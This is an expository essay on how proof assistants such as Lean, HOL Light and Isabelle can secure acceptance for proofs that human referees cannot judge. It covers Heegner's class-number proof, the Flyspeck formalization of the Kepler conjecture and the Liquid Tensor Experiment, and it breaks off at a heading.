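# Can proof assistants win acceptance for proofs that people cannot judge?

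## What does it mean to reject a correct proof, and what does a proof assistant check?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from things already known or assumed. A new theorem normally enters mathematics when other mathematicians, often referees for a journal, have read its proof and found no fault in it. A program called a proof assistant can also check a proof. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. For decades few mathematicians used these programs, because people had to translate each written proof by hand, and a hard one could take years. AI systems now do much of that translation and also write new proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released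 722 mathematics papers at once, and a little under half of them came with Lean code.

Proof assistants are most obviously useful for catching wrong proofs, but they can also keep correct ones from being rejected. Machine checks helped win acceptance for the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and for a theorem of Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen.

### How a correct proof goes unaccepted

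A proof is either correct or not. Its readers may accept it, reject it, or never reach a verdict.

| | Readers accept it | Readers reject it | Readers give no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | The theorem stands | False rejection | False rejection |
| Incorrect proof | False acceptance | The error comes to light | The error stays hidden, though nobody relies on it |

False rejection means turning down a correct proof, or leaving it unaccepted because no verdict was reached. False acceptance means accepting a proof that is wrong or that does not prove the theorem claimed for it. A missing verdict counts as a rejection because it also leaves other mathematicians without a theorem they can build on. The term describes the outcome and does not criticize referees, who are often being honest when they decline to vouch for a proof they cannot follow. Nobody can identify a false rejection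 at the time, because the referee knows the verdict but has to guess whether the proof is correct. The known cases are therefore only those that somebody later put right, and any that nobody revisited are not counted.

Kurt Heegner's is a known case. In 1952 Heegner published a solution to a problem that goes back to Gauss. Adjoin the square root of a negative number to the rational numbers, and in nine of the resulting number systems the integers factor uniquely into primes; the problem was to show that there is no tenth. Number theorists discounted the proof. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls that a conference in Boulder reaffirmed in 1963 that Heegner was wrong. The usual complaint was that he had relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber. Stark, who published his own solution in 1967, a year after Alan Baker's, calls that complaint "absolutely false":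 Heegner did use Weber's conjecture, but in other, unrelated parts of the paper. Only after the new solutions did various mathematicians go back to the 1952 paper and find it sound, according to Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*. Heegner had died in 1965. (Stark is a shade more careful than Patterson. He writes that the method could at the very least be turned into a completely valid proof.)

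Part of the trouble was that Heegner worked with modular functions, which had been out of fashion for half a century, so few people in 1952 could read him with confidence. Unfamiliar concepts make a proof harder to judge than one might expect, because experts do not mainly judge an argument by deducing it again line by line. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, describes the process in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says mathematicians spend many years building mental pictures, attacking them, and correcting them, and a famous colleague can then see in one conversation what took Friedman and his advisor months. If that is right, experts lack the mental pictures they need to judge a proof built on new or forgotten concepts. They can still go through it slowly if they are willing to.

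Length makes a proof hard to judge in a different way, because the chance of missing an error grows with each step. Suppose a referee judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of making no mistakes is about 90% over 100 steps, but less than 1% over 5,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how referees can approve every step they look at and still be unable to certify the whole proof. Something similar happened with the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture. It was not published in full until 2006, and then "without complete certification from the referees", as Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) write in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

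That proof also relied on computer calculations, which are even harder for a reader to judge. Clement Lam showed by computer that there is no projective plane of order 10, that is, no way to arrange 111 points in 111 lines of 11 points each so that any two points share exactly one line. The search took several thousand hours on a supercomputer, and Lam himself described the result as only nearly certain. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), the computer scientist Robert Pollack argued that Lam's result is hard to believe because readers cannot apply their own intuition to it, not because it falls short of absolute certainty, which no human knowledge has. In *mathematical certainty*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he supposed that many subscribers felt sure of Fermat's Last Theorem but unsure of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and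 Wolfgang Haken had proved with a computer in the 1970s. Most of the subscribers had checked neither proof, but they presumably believed that some human being had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A proof is opaque if competent readers cannot follow it or survey it as a whole, whether or not it is correct. Opaque proofs tend to move toward the right of the table. Readable proofs can move the same way if seven hundred papers arrive on one day.

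### The parts of a proof assistant

Underneath every proof assistant is an idea about a hundred years old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof: a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom or comes after two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Take p, "p implies q" and "q implies r" as given. Then the list

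p; p implies q; q; q implies r; r

is a proof of r. To check the third entry, a program looks for the first two and compares symbols. It needs no information about what p means. This is what makes a proof formal: each step follows from axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule.

Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in that form, and it is easy to see why. A proof assistant makes the form usable by letting people write short commands from which the program works out the long list. The following example adapts one from *Basics*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook:

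```
example (x y z : ℝ) : x * y * z = y * (x * z) := by
  rw [mul_comm x y]
  rw [mul_assoc y x z]
```

The first line, up to the sign `:=`, is the statement. It asserts that for any real numbers x, y and z, multiplying x by y and then by z gives the same result as multiplying y by the product of x and z. (The keyword `example` introduces a theorem without a name.) The proof comes after `by`, and consists of two instructions of a kind that Lean users call tactics. The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of a known identity with the other. At the start the goal is the statement itself. The first `rw` swaps x and y, which leaves

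y * x * z = y * (x * z)

and the second moves the brackets on the left, which leaves

y * (x * z) = y * (x * z).

Both sides are now identical, `rw` closes the goal automatically, and the theorem compiles.

The names `mul_comm` and `mul_assoc` refer to facts already proved in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. A line at the top of the file, which the textbook omits for brevity, loads the library. In October 2026, Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). An author can cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from Mathlib, but has to define any concept the library lacks and prove its basic properties before using it.

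The library rests on axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns merging equivalent objects into a single object. A user can add more axioms, and can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal so that work can continue around a gap. Both can be detected because Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains, and a leftover `sorry` appears in that record as an axiom. The dispute over Heegner's paper was about whether his class-number theorem depended on Weber's conjecture. If it had been possible to write the paper in Lean, with the conjecture entered as an axiom, a single command after the theorem would have shown whether its proof depended on the conjecture.

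The last part is the kernel, the small program that checks the steps and on which the reliability of the whole system depends. Tactics produce only a candidate proof term, a complete record of the derivation, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics* describes. The kernel checks that term regardless of how it was found, so a faulty tactic or an AI system that guesses will normally cause an error message rather than a false theorem. Designers try to keep kernels small enough for people to read. HOL Light's has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and Hales and colleagues put its length at a few hundred lines. Even a small kernel can have bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, reported that in July 2026 a bug caused Lean's larger kernel to accept a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

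### When the check fails

Now take away the last line:

```
example (x y z : ℝ) : x * y * z = y * (x * z) := by
  rw [mul_comm x y]
```

This does not compile, and Lean lists what remains to be proved, `y * x * z = y * (x * z)`. The theorem is still true, and any schoolteacher would accept the proof despite the gap. Replacing the whole proof with `ring`, a tactic for identities of this sort, makes the theorem compile again.

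A failed check tells us less than a successful one. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions in the file and its imports. If the check fails, we learn only that this text, on this machine, did not pass as a complete derivation. The statement may be false, or the argument may have a serious hole or skip a step that every expert knows. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) notes that machines are usually "much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician". The computer may also have too little memory. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only when he had access to 96 cores and 500 gigabytes (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena, 2026). Lean's kernel also rejects some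 proofs that are valid in Lean's logic until the author spells out more detail, although Floris van Doorn, who pointed this out in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2019), had never come across one in practice.

The table's middle column doesn't apply to a proof assistant, which can only accept a proof or leave the matter open. To get a machine-checked "no", somebody has to prove the negation of the statement, and even that refutes the theorem without showing where the argument for it went wrong. A failed check becomes a false rejection only if people treat the error message as a verdict or the author gives up. Authors have less reason to give up than when a journal stays silent, because the error message shows the exact goal that is still open and they can try again the same day.

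### Pollack's two questions

Pollack's paper, published in a book in 1998, begins with someone handing you computer files that they say contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is far too long to read, so how could the files give you a reason to believe the theorem?

He splits the problem into two questions. The first is whether it is a theorem, meaning that the files contain a derivation in the formal system they are supposed to use. The second is which theorem it is, because the last line of a perfect derivation may still not be Fermat's Last Theorem.

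A machine can answer the first question, but people may worry about whether to trust it. Pollack proposes writing out the full derivation and running it through a separate, very simple program that does no searching and only confirms that each step follows by a stated rule. Such a program can be short enough to read and understand, much like a proof in a journal. The reader still relies on her own understanding, but she applies it to the checker instead of the proof. Someone who distrusts the computer in the four-colour theorem might therefore reasonably trust the computer here. Pollack argued in *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, sent to the same mailing list, that a program testing the cases of that theorem involves many technicalities peculiar to it, whereas checking a formal system should be very simple, and referees could write checkers of their own. A human referee also has a small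 chance of a slip at every step, so the risk of error grows with the length of the proof. The risk doesn't grow this way with a checker, because a fault in the checker is a single fault that people can look for across every proof it has passed.

No machine can check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the intended theorem is stated in ordinary mathematical language. A person has to compare them, but needs to read only the formal statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any assumptions still outstanding. The statement and its definitions make up the specification. The reader can skip the lemmas in between, which may number in the thousands. Pollack held that this task is no harder than it is for a conventional proof, where a reader must also work out what the theorem asserts. He seems right about Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on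 one line, but less obviously right about theorems whose specifications run to thousands of lines, of which Buzzard gives examples. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the automatic checks it describes all concern the validity of the proof.

Three computer scientists, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had argued in 1979 that none of this could work. They wrote that theorems earn belief gradually, as mathematicians discuss and use them, while a machine-checked proof is believed blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed that belief grows gradually, but argued that it can do so for machine-checked proofs too, because different people can check the same derivation with different programs on different computers. He conceded that belief in a machine's answer rests partly on physics,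 since the hardware must behave as its makers predict, whereas belief in a proof one has read for oneself does not, or at least not in a way that anybody can state.

The case for proof assistants as a cure for false rejection comes from the first question. The kernel receives a statement, a proof term and the library, none of which records who wrote the proof, whether the subject is in fashion, or whether the argument is beautiful or bizarre. Heegner was a private scholar who never held a university appointment, and whatever effect that had on how his proof was received in 1952, it could not affect a kernel's check. The same rules apply to proofs written by machines. The Lean manual does class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones and recommends stricter checks for them, but those checks are meant to catch code that tampers with the checking, and a valid step remains valid.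 A longer proof takes more computing time, but its length does not make the checking less careful, because the same rules apply to every line.

The labour of writing the formal proof kept this from helping most authors. In November 2026 Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who formally verifies his own research papers, published *Lean for the working mathematician*, with instructions for others to do the same. Taylor (2026) writes that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can follow them.

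## How did Flyspeck settle a proof that its referees could not certify?

Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent about twenty work-years on the formal proof of a single theorem, long before AI systems could translate proofs into a form that computers can check. Johannes Kepler stated in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. By January 2003 the referees still could not certify it, and Hales announced that he would have computers check it. He called the project Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K, in that order, for "formal proof of Kepler".

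### Twelve referees

Anyone who claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998 was going to meet suspicion, because Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had made the same claim in 1990. Jeffrey Lagarias tells the story in his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011). Reviewers at the Annals of Mathematics found difficulties in Hsiang's paper. Instead of resubmitting it there, he sent it to the International Journal of Mathematics, which received it in November 1992 and had published all 93 pages by the end of 1993. Other mathematicians then objected to particular steps and to some of Hsiang's methods of argument, and Hales published explicit counterexamples in 1994. Gábor Fejes Tóth, whose father László had drawn up the first detailed strategy for a proof, reviewed the paper for Mathematical Reviews and wrote, "The greater part of the work has yet to be done" (quoted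 in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*). The journal had taken about a year to accept a proof that most specialists came to think incomplete, while Hales and Ferguson waited nearly eight years.

The Annals had approached Hales for the paper. Robert MacPherson, one of its editors, told Plus Magazine that the journal hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs by verifying this one completely. It appointed twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, who did most of their work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They had to check an argument that sources put at 250 to 300 pages, along with more than three gigabytes of code and data. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) puts Hales's own programs at well over 50,000 lines in half a dozen languages. Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines of C, many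 of them copied from one file to the next. By comparison, a 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needs fewer than 3,000 lines. Some of the calculations cited in the text were hard to find in the code.

The referees found no fatal error in the proof, but they did not certify it. According to the editors' foreword to the 2006 publication, the referees had checked particular assertions in detail, found them "essentially correct in every case tested", and ended with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach". They had not checked everything, because the proof involved a great many inequalities with little structure to connect them. Sampling is a weak test of such a list, since a referee who perfectly checks 100 inequalities chosen at random from a thousand will miss a single bad one nine times out of ten. The referees gave only a "passing glance" to the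 program that listed the possible counterexamples, which was over 2,000 lines of Java.

The referees' verdict is best known as "99% certain", a figure that comes from Fejes Tóth's report for the panel. It reached the public through two 2003 press articles, which MathWorld cites. The foreword, which gives no percentage, is probably the better record, because nobody had calculated the 99% and because the foreword distinguishes the approach, which had convinced the referees, from the details, which they had only sampled. MacPherson summed up the outcome as "We failed", and Hales (2022) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that in the end the referees "became exhausted and quit".

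The Annals printed an abridged version of the proof in 2005, and Discrete & Computational Geometry printed the full proof in 2006. The Annals had at first planned to attach a caveat but dropped it, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing*. The journal also changed its policy on computer-assisted proofs. Until then, teams of referees had successfully checked the computer parts thoroughly, but Plus Magazine called the Kepler review the breaking point. The new policy, still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, covers computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. For the computer part, the editors no longer promise a line-by-line check and instead look at how the authors have guarded against error, for example by using interval arithmetic against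 rounding errors, "surveyable" code against programming errors, and repeated calculations against machine faults.

The Kepler code did well on two of these standards and poorly on the third. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, and each wrote his own programs so that they could compare results. But the code was not very surveyable, meaning that an interested person could not readily see that it worked as claimed. Hales's programs changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and he had often left the optimizations uncommented. The policy gave the journal a reasonable basis for publishing, but it could not establish whether the programs were right.

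### Four things to check

The proof has this shape because the conjecture concerns infinitely many balls and cannot be reduced to a few by showing that each ball fills at most 74% of the region closer to its centre than to any other. Twelve balls can touch a central one so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, and the central ball then fills about 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space by themselves, so neighbouring regions must have space to spare, and a proof has to show that this space offsets the excess. Lagarias estimated that doing so involves about 40 balls, and therefore about 120 coordinates, which is too many for a computer to optimize directly.

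In the version that the Flyspeck team formalized, which Hales had largely rewritten, the accounts come down to an inequality about one ball. Take balls of radius 1 and put the centre of one at the origin. Look at the other centres at a distance t between 2 and 2.52, and give each the weight

(2.52 − t) / 0.52.

A ball that touches the central one has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at distance 2.52. The inequality is that the weights never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's pyramid, twelve balls touch the central one, and the next nearest centres are at distance 2√2 (about 2.83), so the total is exactly 12. If the inequality holds for every arrangement, the Kepler conjecture follows.

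The proof supposes that some arrangement of balls violates the Kepler conjecture. One can draw such an arrangement as a graph, with a node for each ball near a central one and lines between nodes whose balls are close together. Pages of geometry then show that the graph must be "tame", meaning it meets a long list of restrictive conditions, such as having only faces with three to six sides. A computer lists every tame graph and shows that no arrangement of balls in space could match any of them. The argument also relies at many points on inequalities proved by computer.

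| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | HOL Light | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | nearly 1,000, cut into more than 23,000 | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The text took the most human labour. Hales wrote a book-length blueprint, *Dense Sphere Packings*, and the team added an 84-page appendix for the hardest passages. Groups in Pittsburgh and Hanoi, among others, then formalized the lemmas in HOL Light one at a time. This suited a scattered team, because once a lemma's statement was fixed, it made no difference who proved it or how.

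For the tame graphs, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program as a set of equations inside Isabelle's logic. They first proved that the rewritten program cannot miss a tame graph. Some of its tests are approximate, but the only error they can cause is keeping a graph that is not tame, which adds a little work later. Isabelle then ran the program through about two billion graphs and confirmed that every graph the program produced was already on the team's list.

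A linear program is a problem about a set of inequalities in which no variable is squared or multiplied by another. Here the task was to show that the inequalities contradict each other. Hales and colleagues give a toy case. Suppose that a counterexample would have to satisfy

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0.

Rounding the constants in the safe direction gives x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first eliminates y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83. But x is at least 5, so there is no such counterexample. The hard part is finding the multiplier 1.42. The real problems have many more variables, and the team left finding their multipliers to ordinary software outside the proof assistant. Nobody has to trust that software, because HOL Light does the multiplying and adding itself, and a bad multiplier would fail to produce a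 contradiction.

The nonlinear inequalities took the most computation. A computer can prove an inequality for infinitely many numbers at once by bounding its terms over a whole interval. For example, the claim might be that x is greater than arctan x for every x from 1 to 2. On that interval arctan x stays between 0.78 and 1.11, so x − arctan x is between 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and 2 − 0.78 = 1.22. This range includes zero, so it doesn't prove the claim. If the interval is cut at 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983 on the left half, so the difference is at least 0.017 there, and it is at least 0.39 on the right half, which proves the claim. Flyspeck's inequalities have up to six variables, and cutting a six-dimensional box finely enough produces far too many pieces. Alexey Solovyev, who did most of this part, therefore used sharper estimates based on derivatives, which prove the arctan claim without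 any cutting.

The reworked inequalities took Hales about ten hours to check in ordinary computer arithmetic. HOL Light took about 500 times as long because it proves the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem. The team ran the job on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. A second run that October, on different machines at Radboud University, used about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

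The team announced on 10 August 2014 that it had finished. The scripts came to about half a million lines, and Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, wrote that they expand into billions of primitive inferences. The project took twenty work-years, as the team had predicted in 2009, when it thought it was halfway through. Other large formalizations, such as that of the four-colour theorem, had started from polished proofs that mathematicians already accepted. Flyspeck started from a proof that had never passed a normal review, so the team was also doing the referees' job.

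### What the theorem says

The formal statement treats a packing as a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with no two different points less than 2 apart. It then asserts that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

the number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Density does not appear in this, but it takes only a few lines to get there. Write N(r) for the number of centres in the container of radius r. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N(r) balls have a total volume of N(r)/r³ times that of the container. Dividing the inequality by r³ gives

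N(r)/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r.

As r grows, c/r tends to zero, leaving π/√18, Kepler's 74%. The bound must also account for balls that cross the container's wall, whether their centres are inside or outside it. Every ball that reaches into the container has its centre within r + 1 of the origin, so the filled share is at most N(r + 1)/r³, which has the same limit.

The formal theorem does not specify how large r must be for the bound to be informative, because it states only that some c exists for each packing. An informal calculation, which Hales cites, shows that c = 24,373 works for all packings, though it is not the best possible value. With that c, the bound is above 100% until r is about 94,000, so it does not restrict the density in smaller containers. The error term, 24,373/r, falls below 0.001 only when r exceeds 24,373,000. If the balls are oranges with a radius of 4 centimetres, the container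 must then have a radius of about 975 kilometres. These large values do not weaken the theorem, because it concerns the limit as r grows.

Without the condition r ≥ 1, the statement would be false. If V has a point at the origin, even the smallest container holds one centre, while the right-hand side approaches zero as r shrinks. The theorem does not rule out other packings as dense as the grocer's pyramid. There are infinitely many, because each new layer of oranges can settle into either of two sets of hollows.

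Hales writes that the team "took pains to remove all mention of measure", the mathematical theory of volume, from the statement. That left fewer definitions for a person to read in answering Pollack's second question, which theorem the files prove. Defining volume in HOL Light requires defining an integral and then which sets have a volume, and a mistake in either definition could change what the theorem means. Stating the theorem by counting points requires only distances, finite sets, square roots and π. The proof itself uses volume throughout, but a bad definition there could only make the proof fail, because the statement does not mention volume. The team could have simplified the statement further by using a cube as the container. That would have removed even π, since the bound for a cube of side s is s³/√32 plus an error term.

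For the definitions that remained, Hales and colleagues added a machine-checked theorem listing facts that a reader would expect of them. For example, the square root of a non-negative x is non-negative and gives x when squared, and a set with one element has size 1. For π, they proved that if the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … is stopped at any term, it differs from π/4 by no more than the size of the next term. Only one number has that property. A sceptic can check these facts without reading how HOL Light constructs the real numbers.

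### Where the parts join

The proof is split across separate program runs. The main HOL Light session proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Other sessions proved those two conditions, and somebody has to check that each condition they proved is the same as the one assumed in the main session.

The connection between Isabelle and HOL Light is more delicate. Bauer and Nipkow had proved in Isabelle that their list was complete, but HOL Light could not import the proof. This was partly because Isabelle had processed the billions of graphs by translating its equations into ordinary program code, running that code and accepting the result as a theorem, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. So Hales translated the statement and all the definitions it uses by hand, and entered it in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales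 and colleagues called this their "single greatest vulnerability to error", adding that the translation was rote and required no mathematical reasoning. In his retrospective, Hales calls it the weakest link in the project. If the HOL Light version were slightly stronger than what Isabelle had proved, the two parts would not form a complete proof, and neither system would report an error.

Several things make such a mistake unlikely. Both systems generated the list of graphs from the same file. The two logics are closely related, and the statement concerns only finitely many finite objects, so in principle it could be written as an enormous formula of "and", "or" and "not" that means the same in any system. There has also been some progress towards removing the join. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a second, partly automatic translation of the definitions, and Solovyev's experiments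 suggested that HOL Light could do the whole classification itself in about 3,000 hours. When Hales described this in 2022, nobody had compared the second translation with his own.

At the other join, the team had to collect the inequalities, which it had proved in more than 23,000 pieces in parallel sessions. By design, HOL Light accepts a theorem from another session only if it can rebuild the proof, so the team made a modified version that accepts an outside theorem if its digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem, its axioms and the complete history of its definitions, back to the kernel's primitive notions, so a theorem about a differently defined arctangent would not pass. This still changed the program that everyone was supposed to trust, and the team listed the change among the things an auditor should inspect.

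Adams carried out such an audit. He held that an auditor must "assume malicious intent", and not argue that an honest mistake would be improbable. An auditor has to rerun the scripts, look for axioms that somebody slipped in, read the definitions, and make sure that the program displays statements correctly. Adams also exported the recorded steps of the main proof and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant for the same kind of logic, designed above all to be trustworthy. The replay confirmed the reasoning in the text, which derives the Kepler conjecture from three computer results. It assumed those results, which cover the graphs, the linear programs and the inequalities, and relied on the systems that had first checked them. Hales and colleagues wrote that the successful replay "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", which is too strong if "the proof" means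 all of it.

### What the checking found

The formalizers corrected hundreds of small errors. Many were misprints, such as 0.2274 for 0.02274, or two constants omitted from the published version. Others needed new mathematics. One lemma cited an earlier theorem for a bound on each half of a region, but the theorem did not give that bound, and the repair took several new computer calculations. Bauer and Nipkow found a bug in the old Java program, in a shortcut that used symmetry. By luck, the 1998 calculation had never run the faulty lines, so its list of graphs was complete, and nearly twice as long as necessary. But the bug caused Hales to miss two graphs in an early draft of the blueprint.

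The most serious error was in the main estimate, the most technical part of the text. The proof divides a sphere around the central ball into regions and needs each region to be a simple polygon. Some regions are not, because they contain an island, a group of neighbouring balls with no connection to the boundary. Hales slid the island rigidly across the sphere until it connected to something, which left the quantities he cared about unchanged. He had overlooked that a ball on the island might first hit another ball on the far side of a barrier. The conclusion was right, but the argument had a gap. In 2009 Hales and colleagues filled it with about a dozen pages showing that the collision cannot happen, because in every such case the barrier keeps the two balls too far apart to touch. Writing the blueprint, rather than using a proof assistant, exposed the gap, because Hales had to spell out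 what the original had passed over.

The referees' doubt was a false rejection of the theorem, but not of the text. The Kepler conjecture is true and the strategy was sound, yet for years other mathematicians could not cite the result without a qualification. Still, the referees were right not to certify every detail of the proof, because a central detail was missing. They don't seem to have known about the hole, which was still there in the 2006 publication, and one could even say that the journals made a small false acceptance when they printed it. The referees did say that the approach was essentially correct and the individual claims probably correct, and Flyspeck confirmed both judgements. They lacked the stamina to reach a verdict, and no amount of further sampling would have turned their strong conviction into one.

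The proof was also never completely rejected. Poonen (2018) quotes the Mathematical Reviews entry for the Annals paper, which says that most of the mathematical community "considered and assumed" the whole proof to be correct. "Assumed" is an unusual word for a theorem in a leading journal, but until 2014 it was accurate, because people believed the result though nobody had checked the whole proof. The formal proof removed the doubt that had remained since 1998 because nobody had the patience to check everything. Forum of Mathematics, Pi published the team's account in 2017. In *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, the journal's publisher, Cambridge University Press, called it "the definitive solution", though a publisher has an interest in praising its own paper.

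That paper also had a referee, who remains anonymous and who reran every part of the verification, including the inequalities, which take thousands of hours to check. Josef Urban, a member of the team, had already done the same. The twelve referees in Budapest had needed to be experts in discrete geometry and to follow both the argument and the code. Hales and colleagues point out that only a small part of auditing a formal proof takes a specialist, and that any trained user of HOL Light and Isabelle can do the rest.

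## What did the Liquid Tensor Experiment settle about Scholze's theorem?

Hales turned to a proof assistant after his referees had given up. Peter Scholze, a number theorist at the University of Bonn and a Fields medallist, asked for a formal proof because he was not sure of his own argument, which hardly anyone else had read. The theorem, joint work with Dustin Clausen, belongs to condensed mathematics, a theory with which the two want to replace topological spaces, a basic notion of modern mathematics. Scholze posted his challenge on Kevin Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, took it up as the Liquid Tensor Experiment and completed the formal proof in Lean on 14 July 2022.

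### Why replace topological spaces?

A topology on a set of points determines which sequences converge and which maps are continuous. Topologies combine badly with algebra. *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry* (Clausen and Scholze, 2026) gives a simple example with two copies of the real numbers. The first has the discrete topology, in which a sequence converges only if it is eventually constant, and the second has the usual topology. The map that sends each number in the first copy to the same number in the second is continuous, respects addition, sends only 0 to 0, and reaches every number. In ordinary algebra, two groups linked by such a map are the same for all purposes. Here they differ, because 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0 in the second copy but not in the first. Algebraists compare objects by looking at what a map sends to zero and what it fails to reach, and here neither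 test detects the difference.

A condensed set records a space by listing the continuous maps into it from certain test spaces, the profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets. One such test space consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and a limit point ∞, and a continuous map from it into a space is a convergent sequence together with its limit. For the real numbers with the discrete topology, these maps give only the eventually constant sequences, while for the real numbers with the usual topology, they give all convergent sequences. The quotient of the convergent sequences by the eventually constant ones is not zero, because 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges but is not eventually constant. The difference between the two topologies therefore becomes an object that algebra can work with, although it has only one point. Most spaces that mathematicians use can be treated as condensed sets without losing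 anything.

Analysis also needs infinite sums and a rule for which ones to allow. Clausen and Scholze first found a rule that works very well for the p-adic numbers, in which a number is small if a high power of the prime p divides it. The rule allows any whole-number coefficients in front of a sequence that tends to zero. It fails for the real numbers because the powers of 1/2 tend to zero, but with coefficients 1, 2, 4, 8, … the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges.

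The obvious repair is to allow only weights x₁, x₂, … for which Σ|xₙ| is finite. This fails for a subtler reason. Consider the map that replaces each xₙ by xₙ log|xₙ|. It does not respect addition, since for two equal positive entries a

2a log 2a − (a log a + a log a) = 2a log 2.

But the error is a fixed multiple of a, so the errors over a whole sequence have a finite total. If we count sequences with a finite total as zero, the map does respect addition. Because log 1 = 0, it sends every sequence with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere to zero, so on those sequences it agrees with the map that sends everything to zero. In a sensible theory of sums, the two maps would then have to agree everywhere, but they differ on the sequence 1/(n (log n)²), starting at n = 2. That sequence has a finite total, but multiplying each term by its logarithm gives terms of size about 1/(n log n), whose total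 is infinite.

Clausen and Scholze therefore require Σ|xₙ|^q to be finite for some q below a fixed p ≤ 1. Raising a small number to a power below 1 makes it larger, so fewer sequences qualify, and the sequence above is excluded. In their sense, a measure spreads such weights over a profinite set S, and 𝓜_q(S) is the space of these measures. A vector space is p-liquid if every map from a profinite set S into it extends in exactly one way to 𝓜_q(S), for every q < p.

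When the exponent is below 1, convexity is lost, meaning that a region may not contain the straight line between two of its points. In the plane, the points with |x|^½ + |y|^½ ≤ 1 form a star with inward-curving sides. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. Many standard tools of analysis assume convexity. Complete spaces that satisfy a weaker form of it are called p-Banach spaces.

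The theorem can now be stated. If 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, S is a profinite set and V is a p-Banach space, then

Extⁱ(𝓜_p′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

The first of these groups, Ext¹(A, B), lists the ways to build a larger object that contains B and leaves A when we divide by B. For example, the integers contain the even numbers, which form a copy of the integers, and dividing by them leaves the two-element group of "even" and "odd". Putting a copy of the integers and the two-element group side by side gives a different object built from the same parts, so the Ext group is not zero. The higher groups concern longer chains of objects. When all the Ext groups are zero, there are no hidden ways of joining measures to V that could affect a calculation.

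Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, call the theorem the technical core of the claim that liquid vector spaces make the real numbers fit the new framework. Given the theorem, mathematicians can do much of functional analysis using algebra, with the hard estimates confined to this one proof.

### The author's doubt

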